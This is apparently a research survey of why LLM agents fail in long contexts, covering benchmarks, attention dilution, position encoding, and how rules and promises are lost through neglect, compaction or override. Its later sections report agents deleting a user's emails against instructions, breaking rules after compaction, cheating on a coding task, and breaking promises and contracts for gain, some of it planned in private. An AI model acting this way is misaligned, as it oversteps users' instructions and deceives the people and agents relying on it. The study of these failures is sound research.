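In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested agents on office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and a course website and entering them in a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same and enlarged the environment, for example by adding courses, emails or products. They measured the environment's size by the number of tokens an agent would need to read to see all the relevant information. Each of the 15 tasks had five versions at every size, so each score below comes from 75 runs.

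| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
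| GLM-4.7 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

*Percentage of tasks completed, by size of the environment in tokens.*

These drops are large, but as in GraphWalks, the task can get harder as the text grows. A run counts as a success only if the whole result is right, and a spreadsheet of 80 exams has more places for an error than one of 5. Suppose Claude had a 96% chance of handling each 8,000 tokens of environment correctly, however much it had already read. It would complete $0.96^{16} = 52\%$ of tasks at 128,000 tokens and $0.96^{32} = 27\%$ at 256,000. The actual scores were 34.0% and 14.7%, so the extra work could account for much of Claude's drop.

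The results also include the effect of deleted history, because the program cut the oldest text when a run exceeded a model's context window. Claude's runs in the 128,000-token environment averaged 433,000 tokens, and its window held 200,000. But GPT-5.2's runs averaged 141,000 tokens with a window of 400,000, and Gemini's averaged 101,000 with a window of about a million, so deletion can't explain most of these two models' losses.

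The number of tool calls is more informative about behaviour. It rose with the size of the environment up to about 96,000 tokens, then largely levelled off for most models. An agent that makes the same number of calls in a 256,000-token environment as in a 96,000-token one explores it only about three-eighths as thoroughly. Models that read more tool output tended to complete more tasks.

One agent had to list all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. The shop had more than 200 products, but the agent stopped after finding no match on the first page of 100, so it never saw the facts it needed. Another agent found the right number but failed to carry it forward, recording a machine's vibration reading as 2.46 after correctly identifying it as 1.61.

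Zeng and colleagues also let agents write code that called the tools and returned only the final result. In the 128,000-token environment, this shortened the contexts and raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 24.0%. The shorter contexts may have helped, but code that loops through every page of a catalogue also solves the exploration problem directly. Compaction changed the scores by less than 3 points in either direction, or about two runs in 75. Salle and colleagues also found that task scores stayed the same across compaction thresholds.

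### Dense logs and many rounds

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the total length fixed while changing the layout of the history. The histories come from a guessing game in which a player identifies a hidden item, such as a Pokémon, from its attributes. Each round contains a search, the search results, a guess, and feedback on which attributes of the guess were right. A rule-based program plays the game, and the model under test answers questions about the finished log. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model reads an agent's history, without letting the model act.

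The same number of tokens can hold hundreds of short rounds or far fewer rounds with long search results. For each question, the team computed how much of the log a model has to go through to gather the evidence. The table shows GPT-4.1's results at 128,000 tokens.

| Layout | Question about | Tokens needed for the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few rounds, long results | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
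| Many short rounds | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Many short rounds | Search results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Few rounds, long results | Search results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy varied by 43 points although total length stayed the same. It fell as the questions required more reading, but four averages can't establish a general rule. The questions about search results also involve different operations from those about feedback. Fang and colleagues conclude that context length alone does not explain the failures. They point to dense tool output and the difficulty of tracking a state that changes over many rounds.

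In the hardest type of question, the model must identify the item that satisfies all the constraints revealed so far. GPT-4.1 answered about 30 to 40% of these questions correctly with real Pokémon at shorter lengths. When the team replaced all names and attributes with meaningless codes, nearly every model scored close to zero. Familiar names had apparently let the models guess from prior knowledge.

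A repeated game resembles the layout with many short rounds. An agent needs most of the log to judge whether its partner has become less reliable, so it could pass a recall test on round 5 and still misjudge the partner.

### How attention gets diluted

Researchers have proposed several causes for these failures inside the model. Most language models use attention to bring information from earlier text into the current step. Each attention head, one of many small units that do this, gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, its weight is

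$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Now suppose that one relevant token scores 8 points above each of $n$ equally irrelevant competitors. Since $e^8 \approx 2981$, its weight is

$$w = \frac{2981}{2981 + n}.$$

The relevant token's attention weight falls from 0.75 with 1,000 competing tokens to 0.03 with 100,000, even though its own score and the competitors' scores stay the same. The attention head then mostly passes on a blend of irrelevant text.

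A model can partly escape this by sharpening its scores. To restore the weight of 0.75 among 100,000 competitors, the relevant token's lead has to rise from 8 to 12.6 points. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove that the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the context length to guarantee a fixed weight in the worst case. Each tenfold increase in length therefore requires only another 2.3 points.

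Competing tokens also differ in their attention scores. If 100,000 tokens of unrelated text each score 15 points below the relevant token, the relevant token keeps an attention weight of 0.97. But three near-copies that score as high as the original leave it with at most a quarter of the weight, even in a short context. Finally, a model of this kind has around a thousand attention heads in successive layers. Only some of them need to attend to the fact, and later heads can get it from tokens that already carry it.

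Liu measured attention directly, using the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in a short context. In more than 126,000 trials on five small models, the attention left on the evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while the logarithm of the context length explained 2 to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, losses stayed close to zero until the attention weight on the evidence fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. In the worked example above, the weight reaches that level at about 5,500 competitors.

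These are correlations, but other experiments intervene on attention. Bansal and colleagues briefly trained a model on the text it was reading, changing only the part that forms each head's queries, which determine what the head attends to. This kept more attention on the target and raised Qwen3-4B's average scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-context benchmarks. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes a model whose prompt loses influence as the model writes more text. Early in training, boosting attention to the prompt just enough to cancel the dilution removed most of that decay. Later in training, the same kind of boost overshot and the prompt's influence grew, so attention is an imperfect measure of the information a head carries.

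Shifting attention doesn't reliably help. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tested an intervention that moved 16 to 24% of attention towards function tokens, such as commas. It brought no improvement in three of four models and had a net effect of about zero in the fourth. This is evidence against average attention as the cause of the decline, but it doesn't test what happens when more attention goes to the specific fact the model needs.

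Irrelevant text can also interfere when there is far too little of it to cause dilution. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, found that putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" weakened the model's support for "Berlin". They traced part of this effect to a small set of attention heads that attend to the irrelevant words and contribute less to the right answer. Blocking about ten of these heads from reading the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks.

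### Position encoding and training text

A model also needs to know where each token is. Many models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates pairs of numbers in a token's internal representation by an angle that depends on its position. The score between two tokens then depends on their content and on the distance $m$ between them:

$$S(m) = \operatorname{Re} \sum_n z_n e^{i m \omega_n}.$$

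Here $z_n$ comes from the content of the two tokens, and $\omega_n$ is the speed at which pair $n$ rotates. In a typical set-up with a context of 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair completes more than 5,000 turns and the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn. The fast pairs let a head tell neighbouring positions apart, but over long distances they act like noise in the score.

Wu, Du and Peng (2026) report in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that this noise can reverse how an attention head ranks two tokens. A head that attends to countries may score "France" above "chair" at one distance and below it at another. Weakening the fast pairs reduces these reversals but makes neighbouring positions harder to distinguish. Across 49 task settings, the main problem was reversals in reasoning tasks and difficulty distinguishing positions in retrieval tasks. This may be one reason reasoning can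 decline when recall does not.

Adjusting the fast pairs, without further training, raised accuracy by up to 20 points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B, though the typical gain may be much smaller. The hidden-filler experiments also support this explanation. They are a poor measure of length in general, but accuracy fell when they changed only the distance between the evidence and the question.

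Training text may explain why models don't learn to compensate. Developers often make long training examples by joining short, unrelated documents. *EntropyLong* (2025) points out that a model can predict such text without using anything from far back. Models trained on examples in which distant text demonstrably helped prediction scored higher on RULER and LongBench-v2, another long-context benchmark.

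*Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, because every version of Qwen2.5-3B in its main experiment trained on 6 billion tokens. Training on naturally long documents worked better than training on repacked ones at longer test lengths, and training on documents chosen for their long-range dependencies worked better still. The benefits varied by ability, so better documents may not improve an agent's state tracking as much as its recall.

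Dilution has the most direct evidence of the three causes, at least for finding facts. The causes can also act together. A model may need sharper scores at long distances, have a position encoding that makes those scores unstable, and have seen too few examples to learn to compensate.

### More reasoning and newer training

Reasoning step by step helps in some long contexts, but it doesn't remove the decline. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from the context and apply it. All the models did worse with longer contexts at every level of reasoning effort, but higher effort helped more models in contexts above 32,000 tokens than in contexts below 4,000. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), a later benchmark with messier material from everyday life, input length alone did not determine how hard a task was.

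Bansal and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they asked models with up to 8 billion parameters to find one error in a log of bank transactions or in a body of code. Extra reasoning helped with short inputs but gave almost no benefit with long ones. The two results are compatible if the models in *CL-bench* could still attend to the relevant text. A model that can't attend to the faulty transaction won't find it by reasoning longer, because it reads the log with the same attention at every step.

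Reasoning can make recall worse. In *RecaLLM* (2026), models had to solve a mathematics problem and use the answer as a key to look up a value in the context. They solved the problem but retrieved the value much less accurately than when they were given the key. Even when they had the right key and the beginning of the entry, they often made up the rest. Training a model to pause its reasoning and copy passages word for word led to strong gains. An agent that reasons at length before each action may therefore need to reread the log just before it chooses.

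Asking a model to think more doesn't restore the reasoning it loses in a long context. When Rodionov and colleagues prompted gpt-oss-120b to use maximum effort, it still wrote 51% less reasoning with the Shakespeare text than without it. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples with irrelevant text almost restored the length of its reasoning. Its accuracy was 93.8% with 32,000 extra tokens and 96.1% without them, so some of the restored reasoning was less effective.

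Newer models do better on Zhang's test. With 64,000 tokens of solved problems around the target, MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points when the target moved from the end to the middle, while the older MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88. Newer models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu stayed within 4 points of their normal scores. But when the surrounding problems were given without solutions, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points across the lengths tested. The unsolved problems may have looked more like requests that still needed an answer, and an agent with several unfinished tasks has many such requests in its history.

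## Forgetting commitments

Suppose a user tells an agent never to send email outside the company. The agent obeys for two hundred steps, then sends a draft contract to an outside lawyer. The user will probably say that it forgot the rule, but that could mean any of three failures:

- Neglect: the rule is still in the context, but the model doesn't act on it.
- Deletion: a compaction or a history limit has removed the rule, so the model can't see it.
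- Override: the model can recall the rule and breaks it anyway, for example because breaking it pays.

Only neglect can be a direct effect of long-context decline. Deletion is an alternative explanation for a forgotten commitment, and override does not require a long context, since it can happen in one of a few hundred tokens.

### Telling the failures apart

An experimenter should first check the exact text the model received just before it broke the rule. If the rule is missing, the failure is deletion. Otherwise, the experimenter can copy the run at that point and ask the copy to state the rule, since asking in the original run would remind the agent. In a second copy, the experimenter can restate the rule just before the action, which should prevent the violation if the cause is neglect but have little effect if it is override.

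| Failure | Rule in the context? | Can the agent state it? | Does restating it help? | Also in short runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Yes | Usually | Yes | Rarely |
| Deletion | No | No | Yes | Only if the program cuts the history |
| Override | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |

A question that checks whether an agent remembers a rule has to ask what the rule says. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), a judge scored how strongly agents professed to follow their rules, and every run got at least 4 out of 5. But under pressure, the agents broke the rules in 2.9 to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. An agent's stated commitment therefore doesn't predict whether it will follow its rules.

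*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a study of long dialogues, separates recall from compliance because a model may be able to report a rule that no longer controls its output. The model may have neglected the rule or overridden it. Restating the rule helps to distinguish the two, but not conclusively, because a repeated instruction may also carry more weight than one given once.

### Prohibitions and requirements

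The best-known evidence for neglect comes from *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), which reports 4,416 trials on 12 models. In each trial, the model helps investigate a fault in a web application. At turn 2 it reads a policy file with eight rules. The user then keeps telling it to continue, and at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 asks for a detailed incident report. A program checks the report against the rules by matching text.

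All eight rules concern formatting. Three are requirements, such as including an incident number, and five are prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. In Mistral Large 3, compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with one requirement stayed at 100%. The difference between prohibitions and requirements looks less consistent across all eight rules.

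| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with an audit tag | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
| No headers | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| No "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |

*Mistral Large 3's compliance in percent, from 30 trials at each turn.*

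Compliance fell sharply for two of the five prohibitions, fell less for a third, and held steady for the other two. The contrast between prohibitions and requirements is also weaker in other models. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, but it ended only 47% of its reports with the required audit tag at turn 5 and 33% at turn 25. Nvidia's Nemotron got better at following all three requirements as the conversation went on.

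A better explanation may be that rules fade when they go against strong habits. Models tend to put bullet points in long reports and log excerpts in code blocks, but they have no habit that conflicts with adding a fixed string to a report. Gamage tried to rule out difficulty as an explanation by comparing two rules classed as hard, the ban on bullet points and the requirement to include the incident number, though copying the same number into every reply doesn't seem very hard.

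The effect also depends on the model. Google's Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even at turn 5, so its overall failure rate could not rise any further. GPT-4.1 showed no clear trend.

Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never reveal a password", since both are instructions in the context that suppress something the model would otherwise do. No one has tested whether models stop following them at the same rate. Developers train models to protect passwords but not to avoid bullet points, so models may well follow the password rule for longer.

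### Does attention dilution explain the fading?

Gamage's explanation is attention dilution, in which the policy file gets less of the model's attention as other text piles up. The paper contains a test of this. In one version of the trial, the model also receives descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. In a padding version, it receives 20 descriptions with the same structure that mention only routine monitoring. Let $F$ be the share of trials in which the model breaks at least one rule. The share of the damage that comes from the content of the tool descriptions, and not from their length, is

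$$\frac{F_{\text{tools}} - F_{\text{padding}}}{F_{\text{tools}} - F_{\text{neither}}}.$$

Tool descriptions raised the failure rate by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 in Llama 3.3 70B. Length accounts for about 5 of those points in Gemini and none in Llama, so 62% of the increase in Gemini and all of it in Llama had some other cause. The padding used to test the effect of length was nearly 2,800 tokens longer than the tool descriptions.

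That is a problem for any account in which all tokens dilute attention equally. It is compatible with a narrower account in which only text that competes with the rule draws attention away from it, as Yinuo Liu found for retrieval. But Gamage could not observe attention in these models, and did not run the padding version on Mistral or the other two models in which the ban on bullet points faded.

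Mistral's results allow a rougher check. At turn 5, the extra tools lowered its compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50%. At turns 10, 13 and 25, compliance was the same with and without them, and at turns 16 and 20 it was slightly higher with them. So after the first few turns, 10,000 more tokens made no consistent difference to this rule, while more turns made a large one. (Gamage's regression across models points the other way, with the number of tokens predicting failure and the number of turns adding nothing.)

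More turns also add more of the agent's own replies to the context. If it used bullet points at turn 8, it has an example to copy at turn 9, and each reply that includes the incident number is an example of doing so. Gamage acknowledges this possibility and proposes testing it by giving models an artificially clean history, but leaves that to future work.

The rule was in the context throughout, so deletion can't explain the failures. Override is harder to exclude, because after the report the experimenter asked the model about timestamps in the logs but never asked it to state the rules. Mistral may have been able to state the ban on bullet points but used them anyway to make the report "clear and detailed".

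### When compaction deletes the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, June 2026) measured what happens when an agent's context is compacted after it learns a rule but before it gets a request that tests the rule. In each of the benchmark's nine tasks, the agent learns a rule early on, does some unrelated work, and then gets a request whose natural completion would break the rule, such as sending a file to an outside address. Seven models did each task three times in every condition, and a program checked their final tool calls.

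With the full history in the context, no model broke the rule it had been given. After one compaction, models broke it in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Models that had never received the rule broke it 47% of the time.

Chen then checked whether the rule was still in the compacted context. When it had survived, the violation rate was 0%, and when it had not, the rate was 38%. Those figures pool several versions of the test. In a smaller set of 81 compaction episodes, which three other models judged, the rates were 0% and 40%, and the rule was missing from 63 summaries. If $q$ is the share of summaries without the rule, the overall rate of violations is

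$$v = q\,v_{\text{lost}} + (1-q)\,v_{\text{kept}} = 0.78 \times 0.40 + 0.22 \times 0 \approx 0.31,$$

which is almost exactly the 30% in the main experiment. Deletion is enough to explain all of it.

Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, since DeepSeek broke rules in 16 of 27 runs (59%) after compaction and 10 of 27 (37%) when no rule was stated. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

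The most direct test used GLM-5.1. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen restored the rule to the same summary. Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke them in 93% of runs with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's. Each of these rates comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large. GLM had seemed more obedient mostly because it wrote better summaries.

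To rule out length as the cause of the violations, Chen gave GLM an uncompacted context with the rule in it, and GLM never broke the rule. But that context was only 5,900 tokens long, while Gamage's trials ran to about 35,000 and many coding agents don't compact until they reach several hundred thousand. The control shows that deletion can cause violations without a long context, but not that GLM would still follow the rule at 100,000 tokens.

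Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit or a required server region, by 50 points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, by only 6 points, because models mostly refuse requests to break them even without a rule. A safety test based on these norms would therefore barely detect the problem.

When Chen cut the budget for summaries from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Over four rounds of compaction, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78%. Rules in the system message, which many programs keep word for word, were safe, unlike rules from the user, a memory file or a tool.

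### Missing rules and unchanged scores

A user may not notice that the rules are no longer in an agent's context, because the agent's work can be as good as before. In one benchmark that Salle and colleagues used, the agent has to rebuild a command-line program without seeing its source code. The task sets three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the summary was missing about one of the three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

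Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The Codex model also compacted most often when the limit was low, so its runs probably make up much of the later data. Part of the apparent rise from one lost rule to two may therefore come from the changing mix of models. The rest is expected because each summary builds on the previous one and nothing restores a lost rule.

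The task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed between compaction limits of 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but it can't recover the rules that way because they were only in the first message.

The agents that cheated in this experiment started before the first compaction, so the experiment doesn't show that losing the rules made them cheat. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even lead agents to leave the rules out of the summary, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to include it.

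They also studied 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Prohibitions do badly here, as in Gamage's trials, but for a different reason. The summary includes descriptions of features because they help the agent continue, but it often omits instructions like "Don't touch the login code" because the agent can continue without them, even if it then does the work incorrectly.

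### Which rules survive

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., August 2026) reported a much lower survival rate of 17% for side constraints, which are user instructions that limit how the agent works without being part of the task. The researchers put one constraint at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens and then compacted the history in several ways. Two of the methods don't use a language model to write a summary and kept practically nothing, which lowers the average. The histories also had little to do with the added constraint, whereas Salle's users were giving instructions about the work they were doing. The survival rate in an ordinary coding session is therefore probably higher than 17%.

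With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules when it summarised research runs but only 6.7% when it summarised chats that moved between many topics.

Wang's team also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding projects. No method kept more than 28.6% of them, but models still chose the compliant action 80 to 86% of the time. Many of these constraints probably require what a careful programmer would do anyway, so losing them may not change how the agent behaves.

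Summaries also lose more rules when the history is longer. On one set of histories, about 90% of rules survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and far fewer did at 100,000. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the start of the history and 80% of those from the end. Halving the history raised the share kept from the start to 59% and barely changed the share kept from the end. The model that writes the summary has to read the whole history, and it seems to overlook old rules much as an agent does. Long-context decline can therefore cause deletion, which makes the two harder to separate than the table above suggests.

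An explicit request to preserve the user's constraints helped, but on the chat histories it raised survival only to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and 38% for a Qwen3 model. Keeping the rules out of the summary worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting rule to a separate list, and attach the list after compaction, and over 90% of rules survived. In Chen's similar remedy, the program reinserts the rule word for word after every compaction, which takes about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero.

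#### The inbox again

Wang and colleagues also recreated the incident in which Summer Yue's agent began clearing her inbox. They asked gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until they said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them.

The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%, close to Chen's figure). It did so in only 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. This is strong evidence that losing the instruction led the agent to delete emails. But when the user restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one reported case, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail. Restating the rule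 doesn't correct a false account of the task, so the agent has two conflicting instructions and may follow the wrong one.

### Neglect and deletion in the same test

Wang's team also measured how much a rule's effect weakens before any compaction. They tested gpt-oss-120b on six rules, such as drafting emails without sending them. The model either chose between two actions or responded freely, with tools available.

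| What the context holds | Chose between two actions | Responded freely |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 43.3 | 27.8 |
| Full history, rule included | 66.0 | 73.4 |
| Summary of that history | 49.3 | 31.8 |
| Summary, then the rule | 97.0 | 99.7 |

*Percentage of responses that complied with the rule. The full histories are about 100,000 tokens long.*

In free responses, having the rule right before the request raised compliance by 71.9 points over having no rule. Having it somewhere in the full history raised compliance by 45.6 points, or 63% as much. After compaction, only about 6% of the effect remained. Neglect therefore removed roughly a third of the rule's effect, and deletion removed nearly all the rest. When the model only had to choose between two actions, neglect removed more than half of the effect. These shares are approximate because the last row of the table has a much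 shorter context as well as a more recent rule.

Including the rule in the full history raised the compliance of two smaller models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-E4B, by little more than a percentage point, although both complied over 99% of the time when the rule came at the end. Both followed the rules more often after compaction than before. If a model tends not to follow old rules, a short summary that sometimes keeps them can work better than the full transcript.

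### Rules that agents recall and break

In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026), agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. When an ordinary program stored their plan outside the model, the rate at which agents abandoned the plan was 0. Without this store, the rate was 1, meaning that the agent departed from the plan at essentially every step that counted. This result may look like evidence that agents abandon plans they still know about.

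But the agents without the store never saw the plan. The program worked out in the background what the full system would have planned, then compared the agent's moves with that plan. An agent can't recall and override something it has never read, so the result is closer to deletion. Arjmandi also describes this kind of drift as the intention being absent from later contexts. The zero also results partly from the design, because the store works through code that doesn't depend on the model's attention.

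The evidence is thin because the comparison comes from one game, with three runs in each condition, and the measure was undefined in one of the three runs without the store. No agent completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs. The result supports keeping a plan outside the context, but it doesn't explain why agents break rules they can see.

In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models developed ideas over several turns while trying to keep to a set of hard constraints. When asked at the end, they restated the constraints with 97.3% accuracy, yet many of their final ideas broke them. An auditor found that 314 runs under pressure had drifted from the constraints. The drift began by turn 2 in 72% of these runs and by turn 3 in 95%.

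A long context can't be the main cause of behaviour that starts at turn 2. The paper doesn't establish whether the models were deferring to the latest message, weighing conflicting instructions or trying to be impressive. Any of these would count as override in a broad sense, even without a deliberate decision to break a rule.

### Promises between agents

An agent is more likely to override a commitment when it is a promise to another agent, because breaking the promise often benefits the agent that breaks it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in single-round games. The researchers gave every player a public announcement, and the model then chose whether to follow its own. The models broke these promises in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most models did so without any sign in their text that they had noticed. The promises were recent and the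 context was short, so long-context decline can't explain this result. An agent's failure to mention a promise in its reasoning is therefore poor evidence that it forgot.

A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026), extended this to ten rounds. In each round, five players each wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played six games. In the games where models broke the most promises, they had planned more than 90% of those breaches in their private plans. A plan is also text that the model produced and may not reflect how it really chose, but it is hard to attribute an action to forgetting when the agent wrote it down beforehand.

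The rate of broken promises rose over a run in only one of the 18 combinations of model and game, and it fell sharply in several. In a game where diners split a bill, Claude broke every promise in the first round and only 6% in the second. If memory loss were the cause, the rate should rise over a run.

The exception was GPT-5.2 in a game where one player has to make a sacrifice or everybody loses. Its rate of broken promises rose from 10% to over 30% within five rounds, and fewer than 5% of the broken promises could be predicted from its private plans. GPT-5.2 had made each promise moments earlier in the same round, so it probably hadn't forgotten them, though the behaviour looks the same from outside. The researchers think it learned that other players would make the sacrifice.

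#### Contracts and Diplomacy

Longer-lasting promises test memory better. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had two agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks of payments and production, with changing prices and spoiled stock. Agents broke the contract with cooperative partners in 16 to 90% of episodes, even when the terms were easy to meet. When the prompt told them not to, or described institutional incentives against it, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1%, and they earned much less.

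The task was no shorter in the second condition, so memory loss can't account for most of the breaches. An instruction to honour the contract might also remind a forgetful agent of it. But the loss of income suggests that the agents had been breaking the contract for profit.

Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, seems well suited to studying long-term promises. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examined 24 games between humans and Cicero, a system built by Meta. It counts a commitment as broken when a player promises a move but leaves it out of its final orders. This measure works for promises about the current turn, but it would miss a broken promise to stay out of Burgundy for the next five game years. An agent is more likely to forget a long-term promise like this.

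*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets ordinary language models play the board game Diplomacy. Each turn, an agent receives the board, its relationships with the other players, recent orders and its own private diary, so it can learn of an old promise from its notes. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2, by 3.1 points, when players couldn't negotiate, but its lead was only 0.65 points when they could, and that could have been chance. Duffy and colleagues had suspected that strong relationships make a player reluctant to take territory from its allies. If that is why o3's lead was smaller, o3 was still holding back because of its agreements in a long game, but this is indirect evidence about whether it kept any particular promise.

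None of these results compares promises due soon with promises due much later while keeping the incentive the same. That comparison would test forgetting directly, ideally with and without a reminder just before the promise is due.

It would also have to exclude two other reasons an agent might not keep a promise even though its memory is fine. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent could never have kept because it lacks the means, such as a promise to check back tomorrow when nothing will start it again. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models, and those that reason before answering, drop a promise when anyone in the conversation tells them to, not just the person they made it to.

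Until someone runs that experiment, the case that agents forget promises rests on the results about rules. Compaction is the clearest danger. If a promise has an 81% chance of surviving each compaction, as the instructions in Salle's coding sessions did, and the chances are independent, it has a 43% chance of surviving four. The other agent can't see that the promise was lost. It may still have the promise in its own context, observe a breach and retaliate. One of the strategies that Sajja and colleagues modelled, the conditional complier, keeps a contract until it sees the other side break it and then protects itself. It would respond the same way whether the other side forgot a delivery or deliberately withheld it.

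As an easy precaution, an agent that is owed something can quote the promise to the agent that made it shortly before it falls due. In Wang's tests, restating a rule after compaction raised compliance to over 90%, although the inbox agent sometimes ignored the reminder. If an agent breaks a promise it has just reread, forgetting is probably not the cause.

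## Misremembering what a partner did

An agent may also stop cooperating because it misremembers its partner's past moves. A tit-for-tat player, which copies its partner's last move, will defect against a cooperative partner if it misreads that move, and the defection will look unprovoked to the partner.

A partner's record is hard to recall because its entries are near-duplicates. Earlier entries remain when a new one is added, although the latest usually matters most.

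Psychologists call memory errors caused by similar items "interference". Proactive interference, in which old items disrupt the recall of newer ones, is a danger for an agent playing tit-for-tat, because it has to recall its partner's latest move. Retroactive interference, in which new items disrupt the recall of older ones, is a danger for an agent playing grim trigger, because it has to remember a defection however long ago it happened.

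### Old values crowd out new ones

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Braque" and later "visual art: Pollock". Each category received between 3 and 400 values, mixed in with those of the other categories, and the model then had to report the latest value of each one. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates $N$:

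$$R(N) \approx a - b \log N.$$

Each doubling of $N$ therefore lowered scores by about the same number of points, so going from 5 updates to 10 lowered them about as much as going from 200 to 400. Larger models declined more slowly. Medium-sized models started with perfect scores, but all except one had dropped to about 0% by 400 updates. Context window size made no significant difference.

The errors also changed as updates accumulated. With few updates, a wrong answer was usually a value from just before the correct one. As updates increased, wrong answers came from much earlier in the stream, and a small but growing share had never appeared in it. With the most updates, models increasingly invented values, although many errors still came from the category's first few entries.

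More updates also make the stream longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. All 46 categories still received 125 or 350 updates each, but the model had to report only some of them. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two categories and scored below 5% when it had to report all 46. Neither the length nor the number of old values changed, so neither can explain the drop, and the experiment measures how many things a model can track at once. The result is reassuring for two-player games, where an agent tracks only one partner, but worrying for an agent that deals with dozens.

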